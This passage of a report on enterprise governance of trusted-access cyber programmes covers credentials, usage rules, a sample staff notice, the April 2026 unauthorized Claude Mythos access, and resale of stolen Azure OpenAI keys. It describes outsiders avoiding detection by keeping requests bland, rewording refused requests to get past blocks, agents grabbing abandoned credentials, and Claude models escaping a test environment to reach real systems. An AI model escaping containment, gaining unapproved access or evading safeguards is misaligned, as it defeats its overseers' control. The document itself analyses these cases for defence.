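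A leftover API key can also prevent the switch to short-lived tokens without anyone noticing, because Anthropic's client software uses the key when a program has both a key and the federation settings. The scanner keeps running, so the team believes the switch has worked. Anthropic provides a command that reports which credential is active. After checking that, the team should remove the key from every place where the program might find it, then delete it in the Console.

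### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If a thief copies an API key that lasts a week at a random moment in that week, the time left on it is equally likely to be anything from zero to seven days. On average, the thief has 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 days to use it.

An access token lasts for the lifetime set in the federation rule or twice the time remaining on the signed token that the program presented, whichever is shorter, but never less than 60 seconds. If the rule allows an hour and the signed token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. An administrator can set the rule's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, but Anthropic's guided setup fills in ten minutes.

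The client software starts replacing a token two minutes before it expires, so a one-hour token stolen at a random moment has between 2 and 60 minutes left, 31 on average. The table assumes that the signed token's lifetime doesn't shorten these periods.

| Credential copied by the thief | Longest remaining use | Average remaining use |
|---|---|---|
| API key that expires after seven days | 7 days | 3.5 days |
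| Access token, 24-hour maximum | 24 hours | About 12 hours |
| Access token, one-hour default | 60 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Access token, ten-minute setting | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |

The average for the weekly key is about 160 times that for the default token. The gap could be wider in practice, because thefts do not happen at random moments. If a developer pastes a new key into a shared file on the day it is created, anyone who finds it that afternoon has almost the full week to use it.

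But half an hour may be enough for an automated attack prepared in advance. By default, the token also carries the same rights as a workspace API key. And the calculation only covers a credential that the thief copies and takes away. A thief who controls the machine running the scanner can read each new token as it arrives, or request more from the identity system, for as long as the intrusion lasts. Anthropic warns that a permanent secret one step earlier, such as a stored cloud password that can produce signed tokens, undermines the arrangement.

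By default, Anthropic accepts each signed token that carries a unique identifier only once, so a thief who copies a used signed token, rather than the access token, cannot reuse it. Badly written retry code can present the same token twice, in which case the second attempt fails. An administrator can fix this by switching the check off, but that removes the protection from every rule that relies on the same issuer, so correcting the code is usually better.

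### Whether a red team may use API keys

Anthropic's page appears to give two incompatible instructions for the upper tiers. Applicants for Red Team and Specialized Access must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps require administrators to turn off API keys in any workspace that has either grant.

The two requirements probably apply to different places. The organisation would attest to how it handles keys in general, including those in its ordinary workspaces, while the workspace with the grant would have no keys at all. The October version of the page supports this reading, because in it Anthropic gave only Defense Access until 15 December to stop using API keys. A grace period for the lowest tier alone would be odd if the higher tiers could keep using them. Alternatively, Anthropic may have written the list of controls before it decided on the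 ban and not updated it.

Either way, the ban applies in practice, because the workspace stays inactive while it allows keys. A red team that reads only the list of controls may build its tools around weekly keys and then have to rebuild them before it can start. The October page refers applicants to a separate article, *CVP Security Requirements*, for the details of each tier. A company unsure what it is attesting to should ask Anthropic for that article before it signs.

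### How the rules compare with NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published their final guidance on protecting identity tokens on 15 September 2026. It recommends that access and identity tokens last no more than an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. Anthropic's default token lifetime matches that limit, and its guided setup uses a much shorter lifetime. The 24-hour maximum is 24 times the limit, and a seven-day key lasts 168 times as long as the guidance recommends for a token.

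The comparison is loose in places. The guidance is voluntary and addresses federal agencies and their cloud providers. It mainly covers cryptographically signed tokens, as Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains, so it applies most directly to the signed token that starts the exchange. A static API key falls outside its main scope.

The guidance also gives a technical reason for short lifetimes. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that some services can validate a token without consulting a central system, so it is not always possible to revoke the token everywhere at once. Where revocation fails, the token works until it expires. A company that chooses long lifetimes for convenience should test, before a theft occurs, whether archiving a service account also stops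 the account's existing access tokens.

NIST and CISA also recommend that a service check a token's audience, the field that identifies which service the token is for. Without that check, a token issued for one system might be accepted by another. An Anthropic federation rule can require an exact audience, and the administrator should set that requirement.

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 offers older and broader advice on privileged accounts. It requires contractors that hold sensitive government information to restrict these accounts to designated people, who must use ordinary accounts for other work. An enterprise can apply the same rule by creating a separate workspace for each grant, so that a tester uses the permissive workspace for a test and a normal one to draft the report. The publication also calls for multi-factor authentication on all accounts. Anthropic goes further by asking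 the upper tiers, and soon Defense Access, to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication.

### Why an agent needs its own account

Letting an AI agent use a person's login is often the quickest way to start it. In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue against this because it destroys accountability. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

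Suppose an engineer at the payments company starts a scanning agent under her own login and leaves it running overnight. The agent follows a reference in the code to a supplier's server and probes that too. The log shows her name, but investigators cannot tell from it whether she asked for the probe. The agent could also have used every other workspace she belongs to. Blocking her login to stop the agent would lock her out too.

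With a service account, the agent's activity appears under its own name. An administrator can remove that account from the workspace without affecting anyone else's access, and the agent keeps working if the engineer changes jobs. Each agent needs its own account, because agents that share one are hard to tell apart in the log. The log does not show who gave the agent its task, so the company has to record that itself, for instance by requiring a named person to approve each job before it starts.

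A separate identity limits what an agent can reach, but not what it tries to do with that access. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent pursuing a broad goal may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more power. This is a good reason to keep other secrets out of the working environment of an agent that writes exploits. NIST followed the post on 27 October with ten principles for agent identity. Under these, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST concedes current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

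The principle is harder to apply to a coding agent that an engineer supervises on her own computer. Anthropic offers a sign-in for interactive sessions, which avoids a stored key but ties the work to her. That is defensible while she reads each proposed action before allowing it, but Fisher and Galluzzo point out that people who receive many such requests start to approve them without reading. Once she leaves the agent to work alone, moving the task to a service account in an isolated environment would be safer.

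### What an attestation leaves unproven

When the programme expanded in October, Help Net Security reported that applicants must provide proof of the security controls for their tier. Anthropic's own page only asks them to attest to the controls, which is a weaker requirement. The documents Anthropic collects from a red team mostly show that the team exists and does offensive work. An ISO 27001 certificate is better evidence of the controls, since an outside auditor has examined how the company manages security. But the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it may not cover the red team's laptops.

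Anthropic's Console checks a workspace's settings and will not activate a red-team workspace that still allows API keys. Anthropic cannot check the company's personnel files or office network in the same way, so it relies on the applicant's word for background checks, device control and outbound restrictions.

An attestation also goes out of date, like the answers on OpenAI's form. Anthropic expects every new user to meet the tier's requirements, but only the administrator who adds them is in a position to check, and that administrator may not know what the company promised.

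The programme owner can reduce this gap by recording who confirmed each control and when. Someone in human resources would confirm background checks, and the administrator would wait for that confirmation before adding a tester. For outbound controls, a network engineer could try once a quarter to reach a forbidden address from a tester's machine and save the result.

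## What approved users are told they may not do

Limits on seats and credentials control who can access a permissive model. Those users also need to know which work the approval covers, and many will learn this from whatever message the provider sends when it approves the company.

### The approval email of 2 September 2026

On 2 September 2026 the company Fintable received one such message, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it would no longer block dual-use work by default on Fintable's account, such as basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work. It would still block command-and-control infrastructure (servers an intruder uses to control compromised machines), mass data exfiltration (copying large amounts of data out of a network) and ransomware development.

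The email followed the scheme in an Anthropic help page from that time, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Anthropic put activities that are almost always malicious in a "prohibited" category, which stayed blocked even for approved users. It put activities with a real defensive use in a "high-risk dual use" category, which the programme made available to vetted users.

Anthropic also limited the approval to the uses the company described in its application, so an analyst who has not seen the application cannot tell from the email whether the approval covers a particular job. If the company described only bug bounty work, a penetration test of its payroll system might fall outside the approval, even though penetration testing is one of the examples. Anthropic now lets customers download their application and terms as a PDF, so the programme owner can show staff the wording.

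### What Anthropic changed within five weeks

On 6 October, 34 days after the email, Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three tiers and published a new list of prohibited activities. Any staff handbook that had copied the email would have been incorrect from that date.

| Activity | Email of 2 September | Anthropic's page on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing and red teaming | Unblocked at a basic level | Needs Red Team Access or higher |
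| Command-and-control infrastructure | Blocked | Not named |
| Mass data exfiltration | Blocked | Not named |
| Ransomware development | Blocked | Not named, but the list bans extortion and mass destruction of data |
| Denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference | Not named | Banned in every tier |
| Any request with a stated malicious purpose | Not named | Banned in every tier |

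The old text could now make the rules seem looser or stricter than they are. Analysts whose company holds Defense Access would read that Anthropic had unblocked red teaming, although that work needs a higher tier on the newer models. A red team would read that command-and-control work was off limits. Anthropic probably allows it in an authorised test, though the page is unclear. Red Team Access covers "adversary emulation" (imitating a real attacker's methods) and building offensive tools, and both often involve command-and-control software. Earlier members keep their old terms for the models they already used, so both columns of the table can apply in one company, depending on which model an analyst selects.

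Anthropic presents both lists as examples, so neither is complete and a use they omit may still be prohibited. The current list doesn't name ransomware, for instance, but Anthropic blocks its deployment even in the red-team tier.

Anthropic published a much longer list when it redeployed Claude Fable 5, an earlier model for the general public. It prohibited techniques that help attackers far more than they help defenders, but acknowledged that defenders regularly use some of them, including data exfiltration and ways of evading detection software. It also reserved the right to add or remove items, so customers can expect techniques to move between categories as vetting improves.

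### How the rules depend on authorisation

OpenAI's current rule depends less on the technique. All Daybreak users must accept its Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using the service to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. On its help page, OpenAI says the ban includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond what was authorised.

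Suppose an engineer at the payments company described earlier asks the model to exploit a flaw in a login page. OpenAI allows the request if the page's owner has agreed to the test, but the same request is abuse if the page belongs to a competitor that has not agreed. The engineer could more easily break the rule by accident if she has permission to test only a copy of the page. If her agent discovers that the copy shares a database with the live system and continues into that system, she has exceeded her authorisation. A useful authorisation therefore names both the systems that may be tested and those the test must not enter.

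In the August version of its participant terms, OpenAI also listed techniques that count as abuse, including credential theft, malware, social engineering and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others). The list covers much of a red team's work, but the terms exempt authorised testing and defensive, educational and research work, provided that the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give practical help to abusers. A tester who develops an exploit with permission and immediately posts it online could lose the exemption, because others could then use it on unpatched systems.

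Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies in full to every tier, has a similar structure. It bans finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation, and exempts lawful testing on systems that the user owns or operates, has permission to test, or finds within the scope of a bug bounty. But the exemption covers only the part of the policy about computer systems. This leaves two ordinary corporate exercises in doubt:

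- Many companies send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The ban on phishing, including imitation websites, is in the policy's section on fraud, where no exemption for authorised tests appears. Anthropic may not intend to catch an exercise that defrauds nobody.
- Some companies flood their own servers with traffic to find out when they fail. The policy's exemption seems to cover this, but the programme's page bans denial-of-service attacks in every tier.

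A company that wants to use Claude for either exercise should ask Anthropic first and keep the written answer.

### Limits that staff may cross without knowing it

Engineers are more likely to mistake a business relationship for permission to test than to set out to attack strangers. The payments company's staff may sign in to a supplier's portal every day, but the supplier has not agreed to let them attack it. Permission has to come from someone with authority over the system, so a colleague who manages the supplier's contract cannot give it.

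Work for clients is harder to recognise, because helping a client is usually part of the job. By default, Anthropic's tiers cover only internal use, meaning security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. The payments software counts as internal even though merchants use it. Bug bounty research also counts, as long as staff do it independently and not for a client. If a merchant asks an engineer to look for flaws in the merchant's own checkout code, that is external use and needs separate approval from Anthropic, even if the merchant has given written permission to test the code.

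OpenAI limits Daybreak to approved internal use and refers companies with outward-facing work to its Daybreak Partner Program. Approved companies may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, according to OpenAI's help page. So the payments company could test a supplier's system for its own protection if the supplier agreed, but it could not sell that test to the supplier as a service.

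Anthropic usually approves companies to do client work as a managed service. The approved company's own staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed, such as a report. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output, so a consultant may not forward an unedited transcript, even if the client is in a hurry and everything in the transcript is correct.

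To apply, an owner or administrator of an organisation that already has a tier describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. They also name a security contact and the company officer who signs off, and accept a further contract, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Each service needs its own application, so a firm that sells both penetration tests and incident response probably needs two. The company cannot edit or withdraw an application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal from the programme.

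A product can cross the same limit gradually. Suppose the payments company's engineers build a tool that checks code for payment flaws, and the sales team later offers it to merchants. If the tool still sends its requests through the permissive workspace, the merchants are using the company's trusted access. In early October Anthropic was not yet considering applications for products. By 2 December it was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, provided Anthropic can retain the data. It still had no route for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids customers to embed Daybreak in anything outsiders use, resell it or pass it on.

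People share logins for ordinary reasons, such as helping a contractor who needs a result before the weekend. OpenAI bans sharing credentials with outsiders. Doing so can also break Anthropic's policy, which forbids giving access to anyone Anthropic has banned, and a banned borrower is unlikely to mention the ban. Staff should not lend access to colleagues outside the approved team either, because those colleagues have no more right to the model than a contractor has.

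### Narrower rules for government work

OpenAI limits its government access to approved government work and applies a stricter list of bans to it. The August terms prohibit offensive operations, phishing, credential theft, data exfiltration, sabotage, denial of service, and deploying or improving malware. OpenAI exempts authorised testing earlier, in the general terms, but does not repeat the exemption here, so it is unclear whether a contractor could run a simulated phishing attack for a government agency that had asked for one. It is safer to treat these bans as absolute until OpenAI confirms otherwise.

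The exclusion of commercial product development could surprise a defence contractor. If its engineers use the government access to find a flaw in code that also appears in a product the contractor sells, protecting the agency's copy is within scope, but further work on the commercial version may not be.

Anthropic's policy allows contracts with some government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if Anthropic considers the remaining safeguards adequate. Staff who move from government to commercial projects may therefore face different rules.

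### Why a missing block is not permission

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reported in April, shortly after joining Anthropic's programme, that the model still answered a kind of request the programme prohibited. One person's account cannot show how often this happens, but even one such failure means that users cannot treat an answer from the model as proof that a request is permitted. Anthropic's own test of its red-team settings also produced no blocks, so a tester who waits for a block before stopping may never see one.

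Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and the company warns approved users that it will sometimes refuse legitimate work. The email of 2 September told users to report a mistaken block through a form, after checking that they were in the approved organisation and that the activity was not prohibited.

Anthropic forbids intentionally bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation, and OpenAI bans circumventing its own. Users may be tempted to reword a refused request until it succeeds. Adding a true fact, such as that the target is the company's own test server, should be harmless. Disguising the request's purpose is much closer to what both companies forbid, and it leaves a misleading record for anyone who later investigates.

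### Whether notices change behaviour

Research on workplace rules modestly supports issuing a staff notice. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) reports a survey of 269 computer users at eight companies. The results suggested that awareness of security policies, training and monitoring deters misuse, partly because people then expect more severe penalties. The evidence is fairly weak because participants described what they would do in imagined situations, and a survey cannot easily show that the policy caused the attitude.

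*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system. Trained staff had a failure rate on simulated phishing emails only 1.7% lower than that of untrained staff.

The second study is much stronger, but it concerns a different problem. Phishing can fool people who know the rule well, whereas an engineer who checks a merchant's code may not know that a rule exists. A notice will probably help most with limits people would not guess, such as the ban on client work. It will do little to prevent haste or bad intent, so the company should also enforce what it can through settings, such as by blocking agents from customer systems.

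### A one-page notice for staff

Suppose the payments company has Anthropic's Defense Access as well as OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Its notice could read as follows.

The notice to approved users, dated 5 December 2026, replaces every earlier version and limits the models to security work on systems the company owns and runs. Even if the model agrees to help, users may not do security work for a client, send a client anything the model has produced, connect the models to anything customers use, or lend their login, key or open session to anyone, including a colleague. They also may not write or run ransomware, destroy data, take a service offline, damage equipment, or disguise a request to get past a block. They may use Claude to investigate incidents, analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real, and Daybreak Red for penetration tests and exploit development. Work on the isolated test network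 needs no further permission, but users need written authorisation before they test a live system, test anything another company owns or hosts, run a phishing exercise, build tools that control other machines remotely, or leave an agent to work alone. The authorisation must name the system, its owner, the dates, the permitted actions and the person in charge. Users who are unsure must ask the security operations manager or, if that person is away, the head of product security, and wait for an answer before starting. If they suspect misuse, or an agent has gone beyond its permitted systems, they must stop work, delete nothing and phone the incident lead on duty at any hour, without waiting until they are certain. The company and the model providers monitor this access, and one breach can end it for everyone.

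Parts of the notice are stricter than the providers' rules. For example, the company requires written authorisation for every unattended agent, which neither provider does. It does so because Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, and because the engineer can use a written scope to set the agent's permissions. The instruction to report even a suspicion, however, comes from OpenAI's participant terms.

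### When to reissue it

Both providers changed their rules repeatedly in 2026. In May, for instance, Anthropic reversed its position and let partners share its Mythos model's findings with others who might have the same weaknesses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). A company still following an April notice might have withheld a warning it was allowed to give.

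| Date in 2026 | Change | What to correct in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Anthropic announces that Mythos users may share findings with others at risk | Any ban on warning other companies |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue and Red | Which work each group of staff may do |
| 6 October | Anthropic introduces three tiers and a new list of bans | Allowed and forbidden work |
| 12 November | Anthropic's new Usage Policy takes effect | Rules for agents that control physical equipment |
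| 15 December | Anthropic stops accepting API keys under Defense Access | Any instructions on how programs sign in |

Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of the November change. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of the revisions as clarifications, but it added controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions by itself. If a fault in plant equipment could injure someone, a team that lets the model operate that equipment without human approval must now have a qualified person who can watch it and stop it at any time.

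Other changes are harder to notice. Anthropic's programme page was still marked "Updated October 6, 2026" on 2 December, although by then the company had added a newer Mythos model and opened applications for products. OpenAI's page shows only the time since its last edit. The programme owner should therefore save a copy of both pages with each version of the notice and compare the text every month.

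The company also needs a new version of the page when it changes tier, gets approval for a client service, buys another firm, or replaces anyone named as a contact. Staff will soon ignore a full page that arrives every few weeks, so each new version should begin with the sentence that changed.

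## April 2026: outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026, a small online group that had never been vetted reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks. Anthropic had reserved the model for its Project Glasswing partners. One member of the group did contract work connected with Anthropic, and the group reportedly got in through that person's access.

### What happened, and who vouches for it

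Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access on announcement day and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026). The demonstration is the strongest evidence, and it implies that the access still worked when the reporters saw it.

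Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the article at greater length and outlines the method. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member had been hired as a contractor by a company and through it had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for evaluation work. The group combined this access with a guess at the new model's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Details of that format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up that works with several leading developers.

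In these extracts, the anonymous source and the contractor appear to be the same person. If so, the assurance that nobody did any harm came from a participant who feared the consequences. That person would know the method well but would have strong reason to play down what the group did with the model.

Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through one of its vendors' environments. On 22 April it told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

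| Question | Anthropic, 21–22 April | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | Investigating a report that they did | Yes, from 7 April |
| By what route? | A vendor's environment, according to the report under investigation | A contractor's permission and a guessed location |
| Did they use it for hacking? | No public answer | No, they built simple websites and similar things |
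| Did they reach anything else? | No evidence of it | Yes, a number of other unreleased Anthropic models |
| Had the access ended? | No public answer | No |

### What came out afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have published a cause, an end date or a remedy. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access, but took this from Bloomberg, so it doesn't show that the access lasted beyond the first day of publicity. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter who linked the activity to an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API. If they are right, the outsiders probably did not use the same route as the Glasswing partners.

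Anthropic later disclosed separate incidents in which models got out of a supplier's environment, rather than people getting into one as in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes three cases in which Claude models reached real computer systems from a test environment that should have had no internet connection. The models were running without their cyber safeguards because Anthropic was measuring what they could do. Anthropic had found a fourth case by 9 September, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to evaluations built by one outside partner. No public evidence connects this partner with the April vendor, but in both cases the weak point was a supplier that ran permissive models under its own controls.

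NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, which covers the company's stock market filing, describes the escaped models but does not mention the April access.

### Who answered for the contractor's access

Anthropic and the company that had hired the contractor should both have been able to end the contractor's permission. If a third firm ran the vendor environment, it could presumably have done so too. Nobody has publicly named a person responsible for this at any of them, and Bloomberg withheld the hiring company's name for security reasons.

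Someone probably approved the contractor before Mythos Preview was available to anyone. Permission to evaluate "Anthropic's models" covers each new model Anthropic adds, without anyone deciding that it should. This may not be what happened, but it would explain how a legitimate evaluator was so close to a restricted model on its first day.

An approved customer can have the same problem. Anthropic added a newer Mythos model to its verification programme this autumn, and each customer's programme owner needs to know whether every approved user gets such additions automatically. If so, the owner should decide separately for each new model who needs it.

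### One person's login or a shared one

Press reports differ on which credentials the group used. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group entered with the credentials of the member who worked for the contractor. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that outsiders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors, and Hackread gives a similar account. The extracts on Slashdot mention only the member's own permission. Although they are not the whole article, the version in which the group used the member's own credentials has slightly better support for now.

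A personal login lets investigators trace activity to one named account, which an administrator can disable in minutes without interrupting the other evaluators. When a vendor's staff share an account, the log shows only the vendor's name, so investigators can't tell whether the contractor, a colleague or a group of outsiders used it. Disabling the shared account also stops everyone's work, which gives people a reason to wait until they are sure it was misused.

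The usual protections would have done little in either case. A hardware key does not stop a person who signs in properly and then lets friends use the session. A seven-day API key would have expired about twice during the fortnight, and a willing insider could have passed on the new one each time. Restricting access to approved devices or network addresses would have helped more, because the other members would have had to work through the contractor's machine. That is slower and puts all the activity in one place, where somebody might notice it.

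### Why a hidden address did not protect the model

Several headlines led with the guessed location. On a well-built service the guess would not have helped, because the server checks who is making each request (authentication) and whether that person may use the requested model (authorisation). Anyone can look up the name of OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, for example, but the server should refuse an unapproved customer who requests it.

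If Bloomberg's source is right, the contractor's login passed the first check, and the second may have been missing or may have covered a whole class of preview models. One Slashdot commenter suspected that Anthropic had controlled access through membership of a general preview group. That is speculation, although it would fit the claim that the outsiders could also reach other unreleased models. Alternatively, the contractor may have had permission for Mythos Preview and broken the rules only by letting others in, in which case the guess would have mattered very little.

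An address is a poor secret. Every legitimate user knows it, it appears in code and logs, and nobody can change it for one person without changing it for everyone. If addresses follow a pattern, a leak of old ones reveals the new one. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor's intruders had got in through an open-source tool the company used. So a weakness in that tool helped expose Mercor, whose data then helped outsiders find Anthropic's model. The address could have leaked without any mistake by the vendor whose environment the outsiders used.

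Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic had exposed details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database shortly before the launch. The April incident was only partly similar, because anyone could open the database, while the April group also needed a credential. In *tymoteusz's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tymoteusz described the two mistakes as similar.

A customer can test its own setup in a few minutes by having someone outside the approved team sign in with an ordinary account and request the permissive model by its exact name. If the request is not refused, the customer has been relying on people not knowing that name. The test is worth repeating whenever the provider adds a model or an administrator reorganises the workspaces.

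Organisations could also use decoys. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that organisations should assume an intruder will get in and set traps that give warning of the intruder's movements. Acalvio sells such traps, so he has an interest in recommending them, but a simple version costs little. A company that runs its own gateway to the models can list a model that does not exist and raise an alarm when anyone requests it, because a legitimate user would have no reason to.

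### Why a reporter seems to have known first

Anthropic's phrase "a report claiming" suggests that the company learned of the access from Bloomberg. It might have noticed earlier and investigated quietly, but then it would have let the group keep using its most restricted model long enough to demonstrate it to a journalist. That seems unlikely unless Anthropic was deliberately monitoring the group.

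According to the extracts on Slashdot, members of the group avoided security prompts and asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic would not detect them. A safeguard classifier would not flag a request for a website.

Somebody could have found the group by looking at the accounts instead. The most useful check is a daily comparison of the people approved for the model with the people who used it, which requires no judgement. The next most useful signs require some interpretation, such as an evaluator's account suddenly being used to build websites, or one login active from several places at once. The vendor was probably in the best position to see these signs, if it kept logs and anyone read them.

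Anthropic did better in October than in April, when outsiders entered its own network. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that Cathedral, a start-up taking part in a bug bounty, got in within 12 hours through weaknesses involving third-party software. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The comparison is a little unfair to the April response, because Cathedral was in Anthropic's own sales, personnel and IT systems, which the company could monitor directly. Cathedral also told Anthropic what it had done, which the Discord group did not.

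Logs can also help after an incident, but only if the search is wide enough. When Anthropic looked for cases of models reaching the internet, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident from January. Its second search, which it described in September, started from about 481 million. A similar search could show whether the April group made only harmless requests, provided the vendor's environment recorded them.

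### What the public record cannot settle

The vendor's name, the number of people who used the model and the date the access ended are not public. The start date is also slightly uncertain. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, wrote that the group got in on the first day, but also that it made many attempts after the model's debut before it succeeded, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. If the group got in later, the access lasted less than a fortnight, though it would still have been open when Bloomberg looked into it.

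The most serious unknown is whether anyone else used the same route. This group became known because somebody in it talked to a reporter, which a group with worse intentions would have had no reason to do. Anthropic said it had no evidence of wider activity, but that was within a day or so of the first news story, when it can hardly have finished looking.

### The case that containment worked

Some of the evidence favours Anthropic. Only a handful of hobbyists got in, nobody has tied an attack to them, and the company found no sign that they moved from the vendor's environment into Anthropic's own systems. Fear of detection seems to have kept them from trying hacking prompts, so monitoring had some effect even though it failed to catch them. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the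 40 or so companies in the programme and that a leak was "bound to happen". If he is right, it is more reasonable to judge a programme by the damage a leak does than by whether one occurs.

Keeping the vendor's environment separate seems to have protected Anthropic, but Anthropic restricted the model to protect everyone else. Someone who used Mythos Preview to break into a hospital would cause damage there without needing to touch Anthropic's systems. The only public evidence about that kind of harm is a participant's word. The outcome also depended on who got in, since a criminal group with the same access could have behaved quite differently.

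Lindner went much further in the other direction and concluded that China must already have the model. His only evidence was how easily a Discord group had gained access. The facts support only a narrower conclusion, that no one is known to have breached Anthropic's own systems, but unauthorized users had access to the model for up to two weeks, apparently without Anthropic noticing.

### What a customer should require of outside testers and suppliers

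IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) notes that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques, and recommends closer scrutiny of AI vendors. Checking a vendor before signing a contract is sensible but would probably not have caught a contractor who held legitimate permission. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* puts more weight on isolation and monitoring throughout an early-access programme, which seems better suited to this case.

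Customers should treat anyone who can reach an approved credential, or the systems that issue it, as having access to the model, even if that person isn't supposed to use it. They should not share their own access with outside testers who want to use the model, because Anthropic expects testing firms to apply in their own name and OpenAI's terms forbid sharing credentials with third parties.

Suppliers who don't need the model but work close to it are easier to overlook. A careful reviewer at the payments company might check only the twelve engineers on its Daybreak list and miss supplier staff who could also reach the model. The firm that runs the company's sign-in system could add one of its own technicians to the permissive role. A contract developer who maintains the automated code scanner could change which job runs under the scanner's identity. A testing agency working on the isolated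 network might find the scanner's credential on a machine there.

The payments company should give each agency tester an individual account that stops working on the day the contract ends. Relying on the monthly review is much weaker, because if an agency finishes on the 3rd and the review is on the 30th, its testers keep their accounts for nearly four weeks, about twice as long as the Discord group reportedly had access. Any change to the permissive role should alert the programme owner, and the supplier should not be able to switch that alert off. The contract should require the supplier to report any suspicion at once, since the company answers to OpenAI for anything done with its credentials.

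A small company may be unable to do some of this because one outside firm runs its email, sign-in system and cloud account. It can still set up a separate account with the model provider and keep the owner logins with its own employees. If its access tier allows, it can also keep that account off the outside firm's sign-in system, though OpenAI's single sign-on rule for Daybreak Red makes this harder. If the outside firm's administrators have to stay involved, the company should ask the provider in writing whether its terms permit that before turning on access.

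## Stolen Azure OpenAI keys and the resale of model access

A thief who copies an API key doesn't need help from anyone inside the company, unlike the outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April with a contractor's help. Criminals were selling access through stolen keys well before the trusted-access programmes began. The best-documented example is a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued the group in December 2024, alleging that it used stolen keys to enter the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models, and sold the access to others. Almost everything known about the group comes from Microsoft.

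### Whose keys they were, and who bought the access

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including unnamed businesses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's original complaint traced the keys to public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day as the amended complaint, repeated that explanation. But in the amended complaint, Microsoft conceded that it did not know how the group had obtained all the keys. At least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data, so some keys may have come from break-ins.

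Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them at various prices; and users. Users typed requests into a simple program, and a relay server passed them to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, so users did not have to steal anything or write any code.

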